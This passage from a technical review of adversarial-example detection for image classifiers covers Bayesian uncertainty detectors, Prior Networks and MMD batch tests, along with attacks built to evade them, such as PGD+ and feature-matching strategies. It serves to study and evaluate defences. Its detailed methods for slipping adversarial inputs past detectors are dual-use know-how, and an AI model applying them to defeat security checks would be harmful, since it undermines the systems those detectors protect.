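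Those two limits assume that accuracy changes along a straight line as the detector rejects the first half of the inputs. Accuracy follows a curve because fewer inputs remain after each rejection. When a perfect detector has rejected 25 of 100 inputs, 50 of the remaining 75 are clean, so accuracy is 67% rather than the 75% a straight line would give. The correct limits are about 15% and 85%, so the lowest scores are slightly closer to complete failure than they seem.

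The average selective accuracies against PGD+ were:

| Inference method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 60.2% | 41.3% | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.3% | 28.9% | 19.7% |
| Parameter-space variational inference | 20.3% | 24.9% | 19.9% |
| Function-space variational inference | 17.5% | 24.2% | 20.1% |

(FashionMNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.) All but one of the scores are below 50%, which means that in those cases the detectors rejected clean inputs more readily than adversarial ones. The first stage of the attack was nearly enough to defeat the detectors by itself. Ordinary PGD, which ignores uncertainty, lowered the scores on CIFAR-10 to 22.9% for dropout and 19.8% for parameter-space variational inference. The single-step FGSM was much easier to detect, which may be why early studies that used only weak attacks reported success.

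HMC on MNIST is an exception. The attack reduced the network's accuracy to less than 1%, but rejecting inputs by uncertainty still scored 10 points above random rejection. On FashionMNIST, HMC fell below 50% but remained well above the other methods. These results partly support Smith and Gal's idea, because the most accurate inference method was also the hardest to evade. But the idea does not explain how the other methods ranked, since function-space variational inference had the lowest score on MNIST and dropout did better than either variational method.

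It is unclear how much we can conclude from the exception. The HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, and Feng and colleagues could not use HMC on larger networks without a supercomputer. A stronger attack might also lower the 60.2% score, since they stopped tuning their attack once the networks' accuracy had collapsed. The score is already far below the 85% that a perfect detector would get.

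They also tested a popular use of Bayesian networks, recognising images of a kind absent from the training data, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier. The attacker only had to make the network less uncertain about these images. Without an attack, selective accuracy was between 75% and 84%. Under attack, it fell to between 15% and 21% for dropout and the variational methods, and for HMC to 47% on MNIST and 45% on FashionMNIST.

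### Attacks on Gaussian processes

Gaussian processes provide another test of whether better inference helps, because they allow exact inference on small regression problems. Classification still requires approximations. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) found that simple thresholds on a Gaussian process's uncertainty rejected many adversarial inputs.

The next year, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, designed an attack to pass such thresholds. It looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the classifier assign the wrong class with more than 95% confidence and no more uncertainty than it had about the clean input:

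$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95 \;\text{ and }\; \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \le \text{uncertainty}(x).$$

They tested the attack on five two-class tasks, including spam detection and telling a 3 from an 8. It succeeded on every input, although the confidence was often about 94.8%, just short of the target. The uncertainty requirement barely increased the changes the attacker had to make. For 3s and 8s, the average change per pixel rose from 0.029 to 0.030.

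The attack targeted a Gaussian process because the uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network varies too irregularly for gradient descent to follow easily. Bayesian neural networks still misclassified many of the resulting inputs with high confidence and low uncertainty. However, when the Bayesian network misclassified inputs that Carlini and Wagner's attack had produced on an ordinary network, its uncertainty was usually high.

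An attacker can therefore get past a Bayesian detector without direct access to it, by attacking another model with similar uncertainty. Grosse and colleagues concluded that uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence. Their evidence is narrower than this conclusion, because it comes from small tasks and a Gaussian process fitted to only 750 examples. However, Feng and colleagues later found the same weakness in larger networks.

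### Prior Networks

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, tried to train a network directly on when to be uncertain. Their Prior Network has one set of weights and outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. A Bayesian neural network instead gets its model uncertainty from disagreement among many sets of weights.

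The network outputs a positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class. The predicted probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the outputs. A larger $\alpha_0$ concentrates the distribution over class probabilities more sharply around that prediction. With three classes, the outputs (100, 100, 100) and (1, 1, 1) both give each class a probability of one third. The first concentrates the distribution near equal probabilities, which indicates with high confidence that the image is ambiguous. The second makes every list of probabilities equally likely, which is what the network should output for an unfamiliar image. The detector computes mutual information from the outputs with a formula, so it needs only one pass through the network.

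Malinin and Gales trained the network to produce a sharp distribution for familiar images, taken from CIFAR-10, and a flat one for unfamiliar images, taken from CIFAR-100. They trained a second version to produce a flat distribution for FGSM inputs as well.

The joint success rate is the share of attacks that both changed the label and passed the detector. The detector's threshold was set so that this rate equalled the share of clean inputs it rejected. Against an ordinary network or Monte Carlo dropout, attackers unaware of the detector had joint success rates above 90% with the basic and momentum iterative methods. The rate peaked at about 80% for a Prior Network trained without adversarial inputs and 15% for one trained with FGSM. Most of the gain therefore came from training on adversarial inputs, not from the Dirichlet output alone.

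An attacker who knew about the detector then tried to swap the network's outputs between its two most likely classes, which would change the label but leave every measure of uncertainty unchanged. This worked almost every time on the ordinary network. On the two Prior Networks, it produced the target label 45% and 40% of the time, and detection ROC-AUC fell by only about 10 percentage points.

Malinin and Gales took this as a sign that adversarial inputs need not be a great security concern if the detector uses the right measure of uncertainty. But the attack could change each pixel by up to 40 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, five times the limit that Feng and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. It often failed even with that much freedom, so it may not have been searching well. The attack also had to match one exact set of outputs, although any confident wrong answer would have passed the detector.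 In 2021, Anna-Kathrin Kopetzki and colleagues attacked several models that output Dirichlet distributions and, according to Feng and colleagues, broke the models' ability to detect unfamiliar data.

### Attacks and defences since 2025

Feng and colleagues put PGD+ together by trial and error. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, derived a more general attack. The attacker chooses any quantity that the model computes as an average over its predictions, sets a target value $G^*$ for it and solves

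$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \big\|\,\mathbb{E}[g(x',y)] - G^*\,\big\|^2.$$

In a classifier, $g$ can be a list with a 1 for the class $y$ and zeros elsewhere, so that its average is the list of predicted class probabilities. The attack raises the entropy if $G^*$ gives every class the same probability and lowers it if $G^*$ gives one class all the probability. The gradient is a product of two averages, and the attack draws separate sampled networks for each because using the same ones for both would bias the estimate. A second version changes the whole predictive distribution, which matters mainly when the model predicts a number instead of a class.

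Arce and colleagues tested both versions on a small Bayesian network trained on MNIST, using pictures of letters as unfamiliar data. Before the attack, entropy was low for digits and high for letters, but a distortion of 0.5 almost removed the difference. Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering the entropy of letters. An attacker can therefore also disrupt a detector by making it reject legitimate inputs, without causing any wrong labels. The network had only two hidden layers of ten units, so the distortion needed for larger networks could be quite different.

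They also tested attackers with limited knowledge, on a model that predicts the quality of wine from chemical measurements. An attacker who knew the training data but not the network's design did nearly as well as a white-box attacker. With only a third of the data, the attack was less accurate but still effective.

Some recent work still reports progress in Bayesian detection of unfamiliar inputs. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found that Bayesian scores did better than their non-Bayesian counterparts with 5,000 or fewer training images. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) improved on mutual information by measuring how much the highest logit varies between sampled networks. These results concern unfamiliar inputs that no attacker designed, and a method that detects them well can still fail against an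 attacker.

Defences against attackers have mostly relied on adversarial training, which trains the network on correctly labelled adversarial inputs. Roland Zimmermann attacked an early Bayesian version, Adv-BNN, with gradients averaged over sampled networks and found it much less robust than it had seemed. Feng and colleagues also objected that such methods replace the training data with adversarial inputs, so the result no longer approximates the original model's posterior.

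Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, addressed this objection by making the attacker part of the model. They assume that an attacker randomly changes each training input $x$ into some $x'$ before the label is assigned, so the probability of a label becomes an average over possible attacks:

$$p(y \mid x, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \mid x,\theta}\big[p(y \mid x', \theta)\big],$$

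where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case with one fixed attack and one set of weights.

On MNIST, PGD with a distortion of up to 2 reduced an undefended Bayesian network's accuracy from 96% to 6%. A network trained on a random mixture of attacks kept 70% accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training kept only 14%, but it was a weak baseline because it used only single-step attacks. The mixture also included PGD, the attack used in the test.

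These figures measure classification accuracy, not detection. To test the networks' uncertainty estimates, Arce and colleagues mixed digits with pictures of clothing, discarded the half with the highest entropy and measured accuracy on the rest. Their attack made the network mislabel the digits and raised its entropy on them, while lowering its entropy on the clothing. The defended networks did better than the undefended one. But a detector has to catch adversarial digits that the network mislabels with low entropy, and this attack raised the entropy on the digits.

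## Two-sample tests with maximum mean discrepancy

The density and dropout scores apply to one input at a time. Grosse and colleagues instead compared a batch of suspicious inputs with a batch of clean ones. They used a general statistical test from *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012), which uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure the difference between two batches.

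The test starts from the null hypothesis that both batches come from the same distribution, and rejects it if the batches differ by more than chance would explain. The operator sets the test's level in advance, usually at 5%. The level is the highest acceptable probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here means raising a false alarm about a clean batch. The test's power is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the distributions differ.

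### The largest difference in averages

Take any function that assigns a number to an image, such as its average brightness. If two distributions are the same, the function has the same average under both. The reverse does not hold, because two sets of images can be equally bright but differ in contrast. MMD therefore considers a whole class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ and takes the largest difference in averages that any of them produces:

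$$\mathrm{MMD}(p,q) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[f(y)]\big).$$

If the class of functions is too large, samples from the same distribution can look completely different. If it contained every continuous function with values between 0 and 1, then for any two samples with no point in common, one of these functions would equal 1 on the first sample and 0 on the second. A class that is too small misses real differences. For example, weighted sums of a number and its square cannot separate two distributions with the same mean and variance but different tails.

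Gretton and colleagues use sums of kernel functions and limit their overall size to keep them smooth. With a Gaussian kernel, this class of functions is still rich enough that the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

For this class, the best function has a simple form. Average the bumps over the points of the first sample, do the same for the second, and subtract. The result is high where the first sample is denser and low where the second is denser, so it is the difference between two kernel density estimates. For samples $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the squared MMD works out to

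$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

One estimate of the squared maximum mean discrepancy is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. It is biased upwards because the first two averages include each point's similarity to itself, which is always 1. An unbiased version leaves those terms out.

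Density estimates become unreliable in many dimensions, but the test is less affected because deciding whether two distributions differ is easier than estimating either of them. Gretton and colleagues got good results on data with far more dimensions than points, where they expected density estimates to be very poor.

### A worked example

Suppose the first sample is {0, 1}, the second is {3, 4}, and the kernel is $\exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two points. The kernel value is 1 at distance 0, 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2, 0.011 at distance 3 and 0.0003 at distance 4.

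- Within the first sample, the average similarity is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803.
- Within the second sample, it is also 0.803.
- Between the samples, the distances are 3, 4, 2 and 3, so the average is (0.011 + 0.0003 + 0.135 + 0.011)/4 = 0.039.

The squared MMD is 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.039, or about 1.53. The largest possible value with this kernel is 2.

A permutation test determines whether 1.53 is more than chance would explain:

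1. Compute the squared MMD of the two samples as they are.
2. Pool all the points, shuffle them, divide them into two new samples of the original sizes and compute the squared MMD again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of all the values, including the original one, that are at least as large as the original.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is no higher than the level.

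If the null hypothesis is true, the labels "first sample" and "second sample" are arbitrary, and every way of dividing the points is equally likely. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that this keeps the false alarm rate within the chosen level for samples of any size.

Four points can form two samples of two in only six ways:

| Split | Ways to get it | Squared MMD |
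|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 against 3 and 4 | 2 | 1.53 |
| 0 and 4 against 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 0 and 3 against 1 and 4 | 2 | 0.34 |

Two of the six splits give a value as high as the original, so the p-value is 2/6 = 1/3. The original split already has the highest value, so samples of two can never produce a lower p-value, however far apart they are. With $n$ points in each sample, the lowest possible p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose $n$ points from $2n$. This is 0.10 for samples of three and 0.029 for samples of four, so a test at the 5% level needs at least four points in each sample.

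In practice, the batches must be much larger, because an attack changes the data far less than in this example. The smallest MMD that the test can detect is proportional to one over the square root of the batch size, so detecting half the difference takes about four times as many inputs. A pool of 100 inputs can be split into two batches of 50 in about $10^{29}$ ways, so the test uses a random sample of shuffles. It computes the kernel values only once, because shuffling changes only which sum each value belongs to.

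Gretton and colleagues also derived thresholds that need no shuffling and hold for any distribution, but tests that use them are much less sensitive. At the 5% level with a Gaussian kernel, one of these thresholds is higher than the largest possible MMD unless each batch has at least 12 points.

### No batch size is always enough

Given enough data, the test will eventually detect any difference between two distributions. Gretton and colleagues showed with an example that no test can guarantee this at a fixed batch size. Suppose someone collects 10,000 clean images and then draws every batch of 100 at random from this collection, with replacement. The batches do not follow the true distribution of clean images, which includes many images outside the collection. But more than 60% of the batches contain no repeats, and those look exactly like 100 new clean images.

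Grosse and colleagues concluded from their argument about distributions that an attacker cannot in theory mislead a statistical test. But that argument doesn't limit how large a batch the test might need, so they measured how many inputs it needed to detect real attacks.

### Results on digits, malware and medical data

Grosse and colleagues used MNIST and two non-image datasets, DREBIN and MicroRNA. DREBIN covers 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious, and they reduced it to 955 yes-or-no features per app. MicroRNA covers 3,966 blood serum samples, 1,280 of them from breast cancer patients, and they used five measurements from each.

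The test ran on the raw inputs, so it did not depend on the classifier and could screen a batch before the classifier received it. The adversarial inputs came from FGSM, JSMA, and attacks designed for two simpler types of classifier. The attack on linear classifiers moves an input at a right angle to the class boundary. The attack on decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, changes the features needed to reach the nearest answer that gives a different class. On MNIST, this attack changed one pixel on average.

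Each test used the biased MMD with a Gaussian kernel, 10,000 resamples of the data and a significance level of 5%. The test was repeated on 200 random pairs of batches, and an attack counted as confidently detected only if the test rejected the null hypothesis all 200 times. This standard is strict, since a test with a power of 98.5% would meet it only about 5% of the time. On clean batches, the test rejected the null hypothesis about 5% of the time, as expected at this level.

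The smallest batches that met the standard were:

| Dataset | FGSM | JSMA | Attack on linear classifiers | Attack on decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | over 500 |
| Android malware | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Medical data | 50 | 10 | not tested | 50 |

Fifty inputs were enough in most cases. Some of the malware results are less impressive than they look, because FGSM and the linear attack gave yes-or-no features values other than 0 and 1. Grosse and colleagues point out that such changes are easy to detect. A check for invalid values would catch each of these inputs individually, without a batch.

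The MMD values on MNIST help explain the differences between attacks. Grosse and colleagues compared sets of 1,000 images with the training data, and also tried some changes that were not attacks:

| Change to the images | MMD |
|---|---|
| None | 0.105 |
| Attack on decision trees (about 1 pixel) | 0.100 |
| JSMA (about 20 pixels) | 0.140 |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.07$ | 0.281 |
| Mirror image | 0.306 |
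| Attack on linear classifiers | 0.524 |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.275$ | 0.603 |
| Gaussian blur | 1.021 |
| Subsampling | 2.159 |

(With a Gaussian kernel, neither the MMD nor its square can exceed 2, so these values must be on a different scale and are comparable only with one another.)

The attack on decision trees did not raise the MMD above its value for unchanged images, so the test failed to detect it even with 500 inputs. JSMA raised the MMD only slightly, and detecting it took larger batches than any other attack the test detected. Blurring raised the MMD more than any attack, so a rejection means that a batch is unusual but not necessarily that someone tampered with it, since a slightly out-of-focus camera could also cause one.

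### Testing class by class

MNIST digits vary so much that a small change is hard to detect, so Grosse and colleagues repeated the test one class at a time. They grouped the adversarial inputs either by their original class or by the wrong class the classifier assigned, and compared each group with training data of that class.

Grouping inputs by either assigned class or original class reduced the batch size needed to detect FGSM from 50 to 10 on the malware and medical data. On MNIST, one grouping reduced the batch size for JSMA from 100 to 50 and made the attack on decision trees detectable with 50 inputs. The other left JSMA at 100 and still missed the attack on decision trees. The better grouping was by assigned class according to the paper's text, but by original class according to its table of results.

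The text is more plausible than the table because an altered 3 that the classifier labels as an 8 still resembles the training 3s, which is also why the density score uses the predicted class. The table's columns may be in the wrong order. This matters because an operator knows only the assigned class.

The batch sizes in these tests are per class. If the inputs are spread evenly over ten classes, 50 per class means 500 in total.

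### What a batch result leaves out

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot show which inputs in a batch are adversarial. Dividing a rejected batch into smaller ones does not help much, because the test loses power as the batches shrink. They also tried the test on a single input and found that it could not handle high-dimensional data with good confidence. For a single input $y$ and a fixed set of clean data, the squared MMD equals a constant minus twice the average kernel value between $y$ and the clean data, so the test becomes a kernel density score computed on pixels.

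An attacker can also hide a few adversarial inputs among many clean ones. When Grosse and colleagues mixed the two, the test became less reliable as the share of clean inputs grew. If a share $s$ of a batch is adversarial, the MMD between the underlying distributions is $s$ times as large as for a fully adversarial batch, so the test needs about $1/s^2$ times as many inputs. If a fully adversarial batch needs 50 inputs, a batch that is 10% adversarial would need about 5,000, 500 of them adversarial.

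False alarms are also a problem when the test is used as a filter. If an operator divides 10,000 clean inputs into batches of 50 and tests each batch at the 5% level, about 10 of the 200 tests will raise a false alarm. Grosse and colleagues say they introduced the test to study adversarial inputs, not as a defence.

To detect individual inputs, they used their classifier with an extra output class. On MNIST, it caught more than 99% of FGSM inputs and 84% of JSMA inputs when trained on the same attack. A version trained only on FGSM caught just 10% of JSMA inputs. Carlini and Wagner trained the extra class on their own attack, and it caught 98.5% of their MNIST inputs when the attacker was unaware of the detector. But a white-box attack succeeded every time and needed only 10% more distortion than on an unprotected network.

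### Carlini and Wagner's attack goes unnoticed

Carlini and Wagner tested MMD in its most favorable setting, where one set contains only clean images and the other is either entirely clean or entirely adversarial. They made the adversarial images with the $L_2$ version of their attack and did nothing to evade the test. On MNIST, a set of 100 images gave a p-value above 0.05, so the test did not detect the attack. On CIFAR-10, it failed even with 10,000 adversarial images, one for every image in the test set.

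They write $a$ for the original MMD and $b$ for the MMD after a shuffle, and state that the test rejects the null hypothesis if $a < b$. This inequality is backwards, because a shuffled value above the original suggests that the original is not unusual. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard rule, which is to reject the null hypothesis if $a$ is greater than the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the shuffled values, where $\alpha$ is the significance level. At the 5% level, the original must exceed 95% of the shuffled values.

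The mistake probably did not affect the results. Carlini and Wagner define the p-value as the share of shuffles in which $a < b$, meaning that the shuffled value $b$ is higher than the original value $a$. This is correct except that it leaves out ties and the original arrangement.

A more serious uncertainty is which clean images they compared with the 10,000 adversarial ones. If they used the originals, the test was almost certain to miss the attack, because each adversarial image would have a near copy in the clean set, making the two sets more alike than most pairs of sets made by shuffling all the images together. Grosse and colleagues avoided this problem in their MMD measurements by drawing images at random from 60,000, so an image and its altered copy rarely appeared together.

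Gao and colleagues later repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, including FGSM, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack. The Gaussian-kernel test again failed to detect the attacks, so the failure is not specific to one experiment.

### Why the two results are compatible

The main difference is how much the pixels change. Grosse and colleagues' FGSM attack on MNIST changed each pixel by 0.275, more than a quarter of the range from black to white. The average distortion of Carlini and Wagner's attack, spread evenly over the image, is only about 0.073 per pixel on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it is about 0.003 per colour value, less than one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

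A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that one pixel varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that an attack shifts it by the same amount in every image. The averages of two batches then differ by two standard errors when each batch contains the following number of images:

| Shift in the pixel | Images needed per batch |
|---|---|
| 0.275 | 7 |
| 0.073 | about 90 |
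| 0.003 | more than 50,000 |

The actual test is more sensitive than this because it combines many pixels. But an attack changes each image differently, so the shifts partly cancel out, which reduces the test's sensitivity. FGSM on MNIST causes less cancellation than most attacks because most of the pixels are black. If the attack keeps pixel values valid, it can only make a black pixel lighter, so many images acquire a similar grey background. CIFAR-10 images have no such uniform background. Gao and colleagues also limited every attack to changes of at most 0.078, less than a third of the change Grosse and colleagues used on MNIST, which helps explain why the test missed even FGSM in Gao's experiments.

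Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests will not detect adversarial inputs without significant modification, because MMD is one of the most powerful tests available and still failed. But a test that lacks power can fail to reject the null hypothesis even when the distributions differ. This happened in their own MNIST results, where a detector by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, based on principal component analysis, caught images made with the same attack by responding to the traces it leaves in the border pixels.

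The adversarial images therefore followed a different distribution, but the MMD test failed to detect the difference. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels uses the ordinary distance between images, which gives a change at the border no more weight than an equal change in the middle of a digit. The much larger differences between people's handwriting hide the faint traces at the border. Carlini and Wagner blamed raw pixels for the failure of several other detectors too. Gao and colleagues attributed the failure of MMD to the Gaussian kernel and its untuned bandwidth, and also questioned the assumption that adversarial inputs are independent of one another.

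## Learned kernels and uncertainty statistics for testing batches

Carlini and Wagner concluded in 2017 that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial inputs. Gao and colleagues made such modifications in 2021, after tracing the earlier failure to three faults: the Gaussian kernel on raw pixels, its untuned bandwidth, and the permutation test's assumption that inputs are independent.

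The kernel and its bandwidth can explain why the tests missed attacks, but dependence cannot, because it makes a test reject too often. Gao and colleagues designed a test, semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), to correct all three faults.

### A kernel on features, tuned for power

SAMMD measures the similarity of two images $x$ and $y$ with the kernel

$$k(x,y) = \big[(1-\epsilon_0)\,s(x,y) + \epsilon_0\big]\,q(x,y),$$

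where $s$ is a Gaussian kernel on the images' feature vectors in the final hidden layer, $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on their pixels, and $\epsilon_0$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose that $\epsilon_0$ is 0.1 and two images have a pixel similarity of 0.9. If their features are also alike, with $s = 0.95$, the kernel value is 0.86. If an attack has changed one image's features so that $s = 0.05$, the value is only 0.13. A kernel on pixels alone would give 0.9 both times. The pixel kernel and the constant $\epsilon_0$ ensure that the MMD is still zero only for identical distributions, even if the network maps different images to the same features.

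A batch test on features could still detect adversarial inputs, even though Carlini and Wagner found that most adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10 have a higher density score than their originals. Each input can have ordinary features while the batch as a whole is spread differently from a clean batch, for example with too many inputs near the centre of a class.

The kernel has three adjustable numbers: $\epsilon_0$ and the two bandwidths. Gao and colleagues chose them by gradient steps that maximise

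$$J = \frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is approximately the standard deviation of the estimated squared MMD for batches of $n$ inputs. For large batches, a higher $J$ means more test power. Suppose that setting A gives a squared MMD of 0.02 with $\sigma = 0.4$, and setting B gives 0.01 with $\sigma = 0.1$. With 500 inputs per batch, A's squared MMD is 1.1 standard deviations above zero and B's is 2.2. Setting B is better although its squared MMD is only half as large.

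This tuning needs examples of the attack. The experiments used 500 clean and 500 adversarial images for tuning, then ran the test on other images from the same two sources. An operator who followed this procedure would need hundreds of suspicious inputs from the same attacker before testing a batch of 50.

Gao and colleagues compared SAMMD with other tests on CIFAR-10, using batches of 500 images and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. SAMMD had the highest power against each of six attacks. It also worked when the features came from a ResNet-34 and the attack targeted a ResNet-18, or the reverse.

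### The wild bootstrap

An attacker who makes several adversarial images from one photograph produces inputs that depend on one another. Gao and colleagues created such a set by attacking each CIFAR-10 test image four times. The permutation test can then raise more false alarms than its level allows, since a batch of 500 inputs may contain only 125 different pictures. They replaced it with the wild bootstrap, which works as follows:

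1. Give every input a random weight $W_t$, where neighbouring weights are related by $W_t = e^{-1/l}\,W_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-e^{-2/l}}\,\varepsilon_t$ and each $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution.
2. Subtract the average weight of each batch from that batch's weights.
3. Multiply every kernel value by the weights of its two inputs, and recompute the squared MMD.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of recomputed values that are at least as large as the original.

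The random weights cancel any systematic difference between the batches but preserve the size of the chance fluctuations. Inputs close together in the sequence get similar weights, so the procedure also preserves dependence between neighbours. The constant $l$ sets how far the similarity between weights extends. Neighbouring weights have a correlation of $e^{-1/l}$, which is about 0.95 for $l = 20$.

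Gao and colleagues tried eight values of $l$ and kept 0.2, which brought the false alarm rate on clean images closest to 5%. At this value, neighbouring weights have a correlation of only 0.007, so the procedure can preserve very little dependence. The clean test images were independent, so choosing $l$ on them could not show how much correction adversarial inputs need.

A detector also may not need this correction. Gao and colleagues demonstrated the excess rejections with adversarial data, and rejecting a batch of adversarial inputs is correct even if their dependence on one another contributed to the rejection. The wild bootstrap would be more useful if clean inputs depended on one another, as when one user uploads a series of similar photographs.

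### Attacks on SAMMD

Gao and colleagues used PGD to make three sets of images with different goals:

| Goal of the attack | Share of images that fooled the classifier |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | 100% |
| Low value of $J$ | 89% |
| Both | 61% |

SAMMD still detected the images from both attacks that tried to lower $J$. Gao and colleagues concluded that trying to evade the test makes adversarial inputs less able to fool the classifier.

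The percentages suggest instead that the search was not working properly. An attack optimized for both wrong labels and a low $J$ should produce more wrong labels than one optimized only for a low $J$, but it produced fewer. The test already classifies clean images as clean, so it is unclear why an attack that only lowers $J$ would change 89% of the labels. A badly scaled loss could be the cause, as it was in Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout score.

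These attacks targeted a version of the test with fixed bandwidths. Gao and colleagues argued that an attacker could do no better, because SAMMD tunes its kernel on part of the batch under test, after the attacker has finished. But the tuning changes only three numbers and leaves the feature network unchanged. A white-box attacker can run the same tuning on their own adversarial inputs and repeat it during the search. They can also optimise against many kernel settings at once, as expectation over transformation does for random changes to an image.

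An attacker could defeat the feature kernel at any bandwidth by matching each adversarial image's features to those of a clean image, and picking these clean images in the same proportions as they occur in normal traffic. The kernel would then be comparing two samples from the same distribution. That leaves the pixel kernel, which had already failed to detect small changes. An exact match might require a visible change to the image, so only an experiment could show how close an attacker can get.

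Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) took up this problem a year later in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*. They observed that many detectors assume natural and adversarial inputs differ statistically, and that most detectors had not been fully evaluated because attacks tailored to a detector are difficult to design. They therefore built a general attack for use against many detectors. In presenting the work, they granted that standard attacks are easy to detect, but warned that tests with tailored attacks can mislead because the attacks are often poorly designed. This warning concerns results like the odd percentages in the SAMMD experiment.

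### Cleaning suspicious batches instead of discarding them

Rejecting a whole batch also discards the clean inputs in it. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025), also titled *One Stone, Two Birds*, combines a tuned MMD detector with a denoiser, a network that tries to remove adversarial changes from an image. The detector compares each batch of 100 inputs with clean validation images. If the MMD is below a threshold, the batch goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise the denoiser processes every image in the batch first.

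The denoiser learns from adversarial images with added Gaussian noise. Training minimises the MMD between its output and clean images, plus a small multiple of the classifier's loss on the correct labels. A false alarm does less harm than with an ordinary detector, because clean images from a flagged batch still reach the classifier.

On CIFAR-10, the combined system labelled 94.2% of clean images correctly. Under a white-box attack on the entire system, with changes of up to 8/255, it labelled 67.5% correctly. The best adversarially trained network of the same size in the comparison labelled 63.4% correctly.

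Zhang and colleagues support the approach with a bound for two-class problems. If an attack leaves every image's true class unchanged, then for any classifier

$$R_{\text{adv}} \le R_{\text{clean}} + d_1,$$

where $R_{\text{adv}}$ and $R_{\text{clean}}$ are the error rates on adversarial and clean inputs. The distance $d_1$ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of images. Zhang and colleagues infer that an attacker who makes adversarial inputs look more like clean data, in order to pass a detector, must also cause fewer errors. They offer this as a reason why batch tests withstand attackers who know about them.

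The bound is correct, but that conclusion doesn't follow from it. Like the earlier argument from error rates, the bound relies on the set of misclassified images, which a detector cannot identify without the correct labels. A detector measures MMD instead, and the MMD can be close to zero when $d_1$ is at its maximum. For example, changing every image imperceptibly could produce images that never occur in the clean data, which would maximise $d_1$ but hardly change a pixel-based MMD.

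The detector also often passed entire mixed batches as clean, so accuracy on the whole batch fell from over 90% to about 80% as the adversarial share grew from zero to 30%. Accuracy on the whole batch can stay high even when the attack succeeds. If 15% of a batch is adversarial and every one of those inputs passes the detector and fools the classifier, accuracy is still about 80%.

EPS-AD, which Shuhai Zhang and others proposed in 2023, avoids the problem of mixed batches by testing inputs one at a time. It uses a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn noise into images, to estimate an image's score, the direction in which the probability density rises fastest. EPS-AD perturbs the input many times and averages the scores, which makes it less dependent on any single estimate. Zhou and colleagues state that attacks built with diffusion models can defeat it. Their support is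 partly indirect, since one of the two attack papers they cite is about evading a denoising defence, not a detector.

### Measuring spread

Zhou and colleagues argue that the remaining weakness of MMD tests arises because MMD mainly detects a shift in a distribution's average position and is less sensitive to changes in spread. Their test, USAD, instead uses the spread statistic and the noise statistic, both computed from the classifier's features.

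With a Gaussian kernel $\ell$, the spread of a batch $Z$ is one minus the average similarity between different inputs in it:

$$V(Z) = 1 - \frac{1}{|Z|(|Z|-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\ell\big(\phi(z_i),\phi(z_j)\big),$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the feature vector of $z$. The spread statistic is the squared difference $(V(X)-V(Y))^2$ between a clean batch $X$ and a suspicious batch $Y$. It rises whether the suspicious features are more scattered than the clean ones or more bunched together.

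For small samples of numbers with the kernel $\exp(-d^2/2)$, the two approaches compare as follows:

| Samples | Squared MMD | Spread statistic |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {3, 4} | 1.53 | 0 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The samples {0, 1} and {3, 4} lie far apart but have equal spread, so the spread statistic is zero. The samples {0, 3} and {1, 2} have the same average but different spreads, and both MMD and the spread statistic detect the difference. MMD therefore responds to spread, and with enough data it would detect any change in it. Zhou and colleagues' objection applies to small batches. In one of their comparisons, adversarial batches had clearly higher variance than clean ones, but their MMD values overlapped heavily.

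### Measuring the reaction to noise

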